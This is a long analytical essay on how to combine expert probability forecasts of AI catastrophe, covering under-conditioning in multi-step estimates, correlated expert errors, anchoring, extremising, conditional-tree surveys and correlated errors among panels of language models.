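Two contested examples can't settle the empirical question of whether people who multiply the probabilities of many steps usually end up too low. One forum commenter nevertheless claimed at least a 90% chance of a severe underestimate whenever somebody multiplies six or more probabilities into a tiny number. The commenter supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the later ones, and multiplied these to get an 8% chance of underestimating none of them. This calculation uses the same method the commenter was criticizing, and it counts any underestimate at any step, however small, as a severe underestimate of the total.

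### Too little conditioning in a three-step example

Failure to condition and between-question correlation are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same wrong number. Suppose again that the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, but now there are three steps, each with an 80% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safe one. The probability that all three happen is the average of 51.2% and 0.8%, or 26%.

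The first three panels below answer questions about this world, and the last about a hypothetical one in which each step has a 50% chance of happening regardless of what happened before.

| Panel | Answers to the three steps | Recombined | Kept together | Right figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and conditions fully | 50%, 68%, 76% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Everyone is unsure and never conditions | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 26% |
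| Half are sure of danger, half of safety | 80% each time, or 20% each time | 12.5% | 26% | 26% |
| Half are gloomy, half cheerful, without evidence | 80% each time, or 20% each time | 12.5% | 26% | 12.5% |

Everyone on the second panel gives the same answers, so there is no between-question correlation, yet the estimate is still less than half what it should be. Keeping each person's answers together can't correct the estimate. On the third panel, each person's answers are consistent with their own beliefs, and the error appears only when an analyst recombines the answers.

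The last two panels give identical answers but need opposite treatments. No statistic calculated from those answers, including the size of the correlation, can show which panel gave them.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous and another thinks the chance is 20%. If they condition fully on the earlier steps having happened, the first answers 68%, 76% and 79% for the three steps, and the second answers 32%, 50% and 68%. Their disagreement shrinks from 36 points to 11 because each step that happens makes both of them more confident that the world is dangerous. If neither conditions, they repeat 68% and 32% at every step and the gap stays at 36 points.

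| Two experts who disagree | Recombined | Kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Both condition fully | 23.3% | 26% |
| Neither conditions | 12.5% | 17.4% |

Failing to condition therefore increases the relative effect of the correlation. The correlation in this case is partly a reasoning error, but shuffling the answers to remove it lowers the estimate from 17.4% to 12.5%, further from the correct figure of 26%. Of the errors described here, only unfounded moods and habits are a reason to shuffle.

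Disagreement that shrinks from one step to the next would be a useful sign that experts are conditioning on the earlier steps, but only if the later steps raise no new questions. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed more about disempowerment (0.5% to 95%) than about whether the systems would be feasible (25% to 90%). They may have conditioned too little, or disempowerment may have raised new disagreements.

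The same mistake makes the total probability too high when any one of several events is enough to cause a catastrophe. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this case. If the three steps were separate routes to a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave each 50% and treated them as independent would put the chance of at least one happening at 87.5%. The right figure is 74%, because avoiding catastrophe by the first route is evidence that the world is safe.

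### Direct and multiplied estimates in the 2022 survey

In the 2022 survey, pooling the direct estimates of the whole risk gave 23.2%, while multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave 18.7%. The direct figure is higher, as Yudkowsky's criticism implies, but the gap looks small.

But the 18.7% comes from pooling the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiplying the results. Bates calculated it that way because earlier analysts had implicitly done the same, and he admitted that this meant changing his method halfway through the table. In the case of Aida and Bjorn, the pooled answer to each of the six steps is 76.8%, and multiplying these gives 20.6%. If both are perfectly consistent, their direct estimates are one in a million and 94.1%, which pool to 0.4%. So the two figures can differ widely even when respondents are consistent, and similar figures aren't evidence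 of consistency.

A fairer test pools each respondent's own product by the same rule as the direct estimates. That gives 2.3%, a tenth of the 23.2% from the direct estimates. Missing answers are unlikely to explain the difference, since they probably made the 2.3% too high. A handful of sceptics is also an unlikely explanation. Only ten respondents gave any answer below 10%, and half of them gave just one. If the other 32 gave direct estimates that matched their products, and everyone answered both kinds of question, the odds from those ten people's direct estimates would have to be about 45,000 times the odds from their products, on average. Most likely, many respondents gave probabilities for the steps that multiply to much less than the total probability they believed.

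Too little conditioning would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The direct question covers every way that out-of-control AGI could cause a catastrophe, including routes that skip a step. Some respondents may have taken their total from public debate and never reconciled it with their estimates for the steps. The error could also be in the direct estimates, as Bates would argue, because people reason badly about long chains. Whichever explanation is right, the inconsistency is within individual rows, so an analyst can't remove it by choosing how to combine them.

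### Experiments on splitting a question

Splitting a question helps only if people's errors on the parts do less damage than their error on the whole. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed this trade-off in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). The role of correlation is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale. If someone's errors in ln p have standard deviation σ at each of k steps and correlation ρ between any two steps, the error in the logarithm of the product has variance

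kσ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.35 at each of six steps, so that σ is 0.3. If the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2.1, but a correlation of 0.5 between them raises that factor to 4. Estimating the whole directly would then be better unless that estimate is typically wrong by more than a factor of 4. In a 2001 review of the research on decomposition, MacGregor also warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. He advised splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts better than the whole.

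There is little experimental evidence on whether splitting a forecast into parts makes it more accurate. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared split forecasts with a control group's forecasts of the whole. In one experiment that made this comparison, people forecast a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. In another, they did better by estimating the effects of several special events one at a time. The review also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people out. As niplav notes, splitting a time series is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

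niplav then tested multiplication on a language model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, using 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after its training ended. One prompt asked for a probability directly. The other asked the model to list the necessary factors, give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply. The average log score, where zero is perfect, was −0.439 for the direct forecasts and −0.206 for the multiplied ones. Assuming natural logarithms, the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 64% with the first prompt and 81% with the second. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result.

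This is some evidence against the claim that splitting a question usually makes forecasts worse. But the direct prompt told the model to reply with only a probability, while the second prompt let it reason before answering, so the improvement may come from the reasoning. niplav guesses that multiplying does push forecasts towards zero, but that thinking more carefully outweighs this. A prompt that asked the model to think step by step without multiplying would help to separate the two effects, and niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that such a prompt would do best.

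The scores also depend on the mix of questions. If most of them resolved "no", any method that lowers probabilities would tend to score well, but the same bias could lead to a harmful underestimate of an event that is 10% likely. A single model answered every question, so the test contains no disagreement between experts and can't show whether correlation across a panel is informative.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

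The most direct test would use chains of events that resolve soon, such as drugs moving through clinical trials or bills moving through a legislature. A panel would give a conditional probability for every stage in advance. Whenever a first stage succeeded, an analyst would pool the second-stage forecasts twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on forecasters who had given the first stage a high probability. The correlation would contain information if the second method scored better over many chains, and would look more like mood if it scored worse.

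Such a test needs many chains, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, only one chain in 32 reaches its sixth stage. A positive result would also show only that the correlation is informative about drugs or bills, and people who are pessimistic about AI may have different reasons.

Testing whether splitting helps people would take less work. niplav estimates that four forecasters, spending 20 minutes on each question, could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some directly and some by multiplying the probabilities of the parts. A sample that small could detect only a large difference between the two methods.

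Asking experts for their reasons might reveal a shared cause of their answers. If those who gave high answers on alignment and containment all mention sudden jumps in capability, and those who gave low answers mention slow progress, one disagreement probably explains both. But a gloomy person can usually find an argument for each gloomy answer, so the reasons may reflect mood instead. A researcher could check for this by adding questions unrelated to AI. Someone who gives high answers to those too is more likely to have a general habit of answering high than an insight into AI.

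A researcher could also test whether forecasters take earlier steps into account when estimating a later one. One group would estimate the chance that people fail to contain a dangerous AI, without being given any assumptions. A second group would make the same estimate after being told to suppose that alignment had proved difficult and that a deployed system had already caused great damage. If both groups gave the same answers, either they think the steps are unrelated or they aren't taking the assumptions into account. A third group could read a detailed account of how the damage happened. If its answers differed greatly from the second group's, that would suggest people don't properly imagine an event when they are only told to suppose it has happened, although the details of the account could also sway them.

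Asking experts to assume the suspected cause would separate mood from information more clearly. Suppose two experts put the probability of containment failure at 80% and 20%, and a researcher then asks both to assume that AI progress is sudden. If their answers change to 80% and 70%, most of their disagreement was about the speed of progress, but if they change to 85% and 25%, it was about something else.

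### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for asking this kind of question systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as the population falling below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

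A chain like Carlsmith's asks only about the branch where every step happens, but a conditional tree asks about both branches. This allows a consistency check. If U is extinction and C is the earlier event, a consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

A forecaster who gives extinction a 10% probability and an earlier event 20%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to 30% if the event happened, must lower it to 5% if it didn't. A forecaster who says the estimate would be the same in both cases either considers the event irrelevant or has failed to condition on it.

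The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer to a question should change a forecast on average, given how likely each answer is. A question about an event that would transform someone's view but almost certainly won't happen scores low. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The highest-scoring question was about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective.

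These scores help identify possible shared causes. The experts tended to learn most from questions about alignment and concrete harms. The superforecasters also valued questions about harms, but valued those about alignment less. If that difference is real, resolving the alignment question would move the experts' forecasts much more than the superforecasters', and a single shared cause couldn't explain the whole disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues consider their evidence on this weak, because the samples were small and participants made some forecasts very quickly. The experts were also all highly worried and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate differences in outlook from differences in training or forecasting skill.

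Different experts answered different questions, so to show how the group would update, the researchers multiplied its average extinction estimate, 17%, by the average proportional change for each event. This mixes answers from different people, as recombining does. For the value of information, they instead calculated each person's score and then averaged the scores. They caution that the two methods can give quite different results.

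The trees record how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they will. The researchers propose checking for a difference as questions begin to resolve in 2030. If an event happens and forecasters change their forecasts much more than they had predicted, they had conditioned too little on that event in advance, as Yudkowsky's charge implies.

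## How many independent experts a panel contains

An error that the whole panel makes at the same step remains in the result, no matter how an analyst pairs the answers to different steps. Averaging cancels overestimates against underestimates, but it can't remove an error that all the experts make in the same direction.

### Counting correlated experts

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent information sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case assumes that every expert's error has the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has the same correlation r.

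The sum of n such errors has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². The first term adds up the experts' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between them. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

Var(average error) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

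m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 42 experts and a correlation of 0.2, m is 42/9.2, or about 4.6. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so no panel with a correlation of 0.2 is worth more than five independent experts, even if it has thousands of members.

| Panel size | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
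| 42 | 8.24 | 4.57 | 1.95 |
| 200 | 9.57 | 4.90 | 1.99 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a second expert adds the equivalent of two-thirds of an independent expert, while a 43rd adds less than a hundredth. The 43rd adds so little because averaging 42 forecasts has already removed most of the individual errors, and what remains is mostly an error that the 43rd expert shares. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a follow-up paper, aimed to give an intuition for their surprising result.

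Nobody can measure r, the correlation between experts, for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Wilson found correlations of 0.67 or more between experts in other fields. At that level, a panel would be equivalent to at most 1.5 independent experts, however large it was, though Wilson's experts answered different kinds of question.

### What a shared error does to the estimate

An analyst can think of each expert's error as a shared part, with variance rσ², plus a personal part, with variance (1 − r)σ². The average of n experts then has a variance of

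rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

Adding experts to a panel reduces only the effect of their personal errors on its average. The panel's answers can be used to estimate only those personal errors, because the shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

Suppose 42 answers to one step have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the same 10-point spread implies a shared error of about 5 points, and the standard error of the average rises to 5.2 points. Resampling the 42 respondents, which measures how much the average varies with who took part, would still give 1.5 points because every resampled panel has the same shared error.

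The correlation doesn't change the average. A shared error may have pushed the answers up or down, and the correlation can't be used to tell which. An analyst who learns that r is 0.2 rather than zero should report the same figure for the step, with a wider range around it.

An error shared by every step changes the estimate for the whole chain. Suppose a panel averages 68% at each of six steps, which multiplies to 9.9%. An analyst suspects that the panel's shared reading has biased all six averages in the same direction, so that the right figures are equally likely to be a fifth higher, 81.6%, or a fifth lower, 54.4%. The product is then either 29.5% or 2.6%, and the analyst's probability of catastrophe should be the average of those, 16.1%. This is the same problem as with the two pumps, with the panel's averages in place of the failure rates. It can arise even if the experts' answers are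 uncorrelated between questions, and keeping each expert's answers together doesn't fix it.

The average should also change when some experts' errors are more closely correlated than others'. Suppose two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they work from the same data, while a third expert's errors are unrelated to theirs. If all three are equally reliable, the most accurate weighted average gives the third expert 47% of the weight and each of the others 26%. If the correlated pair both say 30% and the third says 6%, the estimate falls from 22% with equal weights to about 19%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* sets out a general model for such adjustments. The analyst needs to know how the experts depend on one another, which a survey's published table of answers rarely shows.

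### Recruitment and discussion

Bates found his respondents on three websites whose readers overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited more widely for its 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but many of the experts still shared a background. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

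Dropouts may have left the expert group more uniform. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts willing to spend months arguing about extinction were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments that AI might kill everyone. Nobody has tested that explanation, but if it is right, the remaining experts would tend to overestimate the risk from AI together.

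Superforecasters share influences too. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. This affects how we should read the finding that participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower chances of extinction from AI. The tournament rewarded these predictions on questions about years after 2030 because nobody could check the forecasts themselves in time. The best-scoring superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five best-scoring AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

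Those lower figures deserve extra weight if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar accepts that familiarity could explain this. If so, an analyst who weights people by these scores may be giving the most weight to those whose errors are most like everyone else's.

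Discussion spreads information within a group, but it can also spread mistakes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. Their continued disagreement suggests that the second group adds something the first lacks.

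Forty experts from one community, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, are equivalent to 1.95 independent experts. Adding 40 more from the same community raises that to only 1.98. If the extra 40 come from a different community, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first group's, the combined panel is equivalent to 2.8 independent experts. However, mixing communities can create a problem for anyone who plans to recombine answers, because it can strengthen the between-question correlation, as it did in the combined panel of Carlsmith's reviewers and superforecasters.

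### Anchoring

People asked to estimate an uncertain number tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The tournament gave participants background material on AI risk that included earlier forecasts and surveys. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum listed seven of them: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven are 5%, and the critic doubted that the final answers ended up near that figure by coincidence.

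Participants' recollections offer some support. One, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the most alarmed estimates available and hadn't wanted to go higher. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of one group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own numbers. People who do that would repeat any mistake in how he divided the problem into steps.

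The final figures fit the critic's theory only in part. The AI experts' median of 3% is close to 5%, but the superforecasters had the same material and their median was about one-thirteenth of 5%. Among individual superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The critic thought the superforecasters' median was lower because they are better at resisting an anchor and noticed that most of the estimates came from effective altruists. That may be right, but it is hard to distinguish from the simpler possibility that the experts had reached their views before the tournament began. The institute could test the two explanations by giving a random half of a future panel a different list of estimates, or none.

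Published estimates also vary more than those on the critic's list. Hadshar compares the tournament's extinction forecasts with earlier estimates that include 1.9% and 0.0005% as well as two of 5%. Some of these figures measure slightly different outcomes or have different deadlines.

The wording of a question can also act as an anchor. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell below 1 in 10 million. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change a catastrophe estimate by a factor of several hundred. Panel members usually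 all answer in the same format, so they would share any such error, and averaging their answers would not remove it.

### When to push the average further

Sometimes the right estimate is more extreme than any expert's. Extremising means moving a pooled forecast away from the base rate, the probability people would give without any special evidence. Whether this improves the forecast depends on how much of their information the experts share.

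Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1:9, and three experts each say 25%, or odds of 1:3. Each has seen evidence that triples the odds. If they have seen three unrelated pieces of evidence, someone who knew all three would triple the odds three times, from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. If they have all read the same report, the odds should triple only once, and 25% is already correct. The experts give the same forecasts in both cases, so averaging them gives 25% either way.

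Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this problem of experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. For a yes-or-no event, the arithmetic is simplest in log odds. Let b be the log odds that the shared information supports, and let xᵢ be the change that expert i's private evidence justifies. Expert i then reports b + xᵢ. If the private pieces of evidence are independent of one another once we know whether the event happens, the evidence as a whole supports

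b + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

The average of the experts' log odds is only b plus the average of the xs. To recover the sum of the xs, an analyst should multiply the difference between the experts' average and b by n. When the experts share all their information, every x is zero and their average equals b.

On most panels, the experts share some evidence and hold some privately, so an analyst can easily extremise too much. Suppose three experts have all read a report that triples the odds, and each also has a private clue that doubles them. All three say 40%. The report and three clues together justify odds of 8:3, or 73%. An analyst who treats all the experts' evidence as private will count the report three times and arrive at 96%.

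The rule that Satopää and colleagues tested on geopolitical questions is based instead on a model in which forecasters' log odds are all too close to zero by the same factor, with some random error added. Averaging the log odds reduces the random error, and multiplying the average by a number greater than 1 corrects the shared bias toward zero. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the odds to that power.

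Extremising a forecast by raising its odds to a power above 1 moves it away from 50%, which may be far from the base rate. If the base rate is 10% and three experts with separate evidence each say 25%, their combined evidence justifies raising the forecast to 75%, but squaring the odds of 25% lowers it to 1:9, or 10%. An AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, so an analyst can't easily tell which direction is right. With a pooled forecast of 10% and a power of 1.5, extremising away from 50% gives 3.6%, while extremising away from a base rate of 1% gives 27%.

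Extremising a chain of steps is also difficult because the result depends on whether the rule is applied to each step or to their product. The six averages in Bates's survey run from 57% to 97.2%. Because all are above half, raising the odds of each to the power 1.5 increases every one, and the product rises from 18.7% to 29%. Applying the same rule directly to the 18.7% lowers it to about 10%. Both versions also assume that the 42 respondents had a good deal of separate information. That is a generous assumption for people who read the same few websites and the same report by Carlsmith, so it seems safer not to extremise at all.

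### Panels of language models

An analyst could enlarge a panel with forecasts from many language models, or from one model given many personas. Whether this helps depends on how often their forecasts contain the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Some of this agreement could come from tempting wrong options, or from mistakes in the answer key that mark several models wrong for the same right answer.

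Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel made up of the best model from each company will therefore be less varied than it looks. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer would count as a single expert on a forecasting panel, because they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

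In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was its distance from a human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the formula gives the 20 models an effective number of roughly 1.5 independent raters. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because any mistake in the human rating shows up in every model's error and makes the models look more alike than they are.

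Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used the models, about 20% got none, as we would expect with five or six independent firms. Part of that overlap is legitimate, since a strong applicant should impress every firm.

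These are tests of knowledge and of judging résumés, so the numbers may not apply to forecasting. They also cover only models available by mid-2025, and newer models' errors could be even more correlated if more accurate models continue to share more errors. Forecasting errors are harder to interpret. When an event with a 90% chance fails to happen, all the good forecasters are wrong in the same direction without having made any mistake, so a correlation calculated from yes-or-no outcomes will exaggerate how many mistakes they share.

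Using one model to grade the others doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks correct answers wrong when they differ from its own.

Asking one model the same question in different ways looks even less promising. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that a single model produces too little variety in tasks such as writing code, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness doesn't fix this. Assigning the model personas, such as an economist or a sceptical engineer, may produce more varied numbers, but variety alone doesn't help.

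Suppose a model's error on a question has variance σ², and each of 100 personas adds an independent random error with the same variance. The correlation between the personas' errors is then 0.5, and by the formula they are equivalent to about two independent experts. But each persona's error has a variance of 2σ², so the average of all 100 has a variance of 1.01σ², slightly worse than asking the model once. The personas lower the correlation by making each answer less accurate. They would improve the forecast only if they led the model to use knowledge it would otherwise have ignored. An analyst could check for that by comparing the personas' average with the model's ordinary answer on questions that have already resolved.
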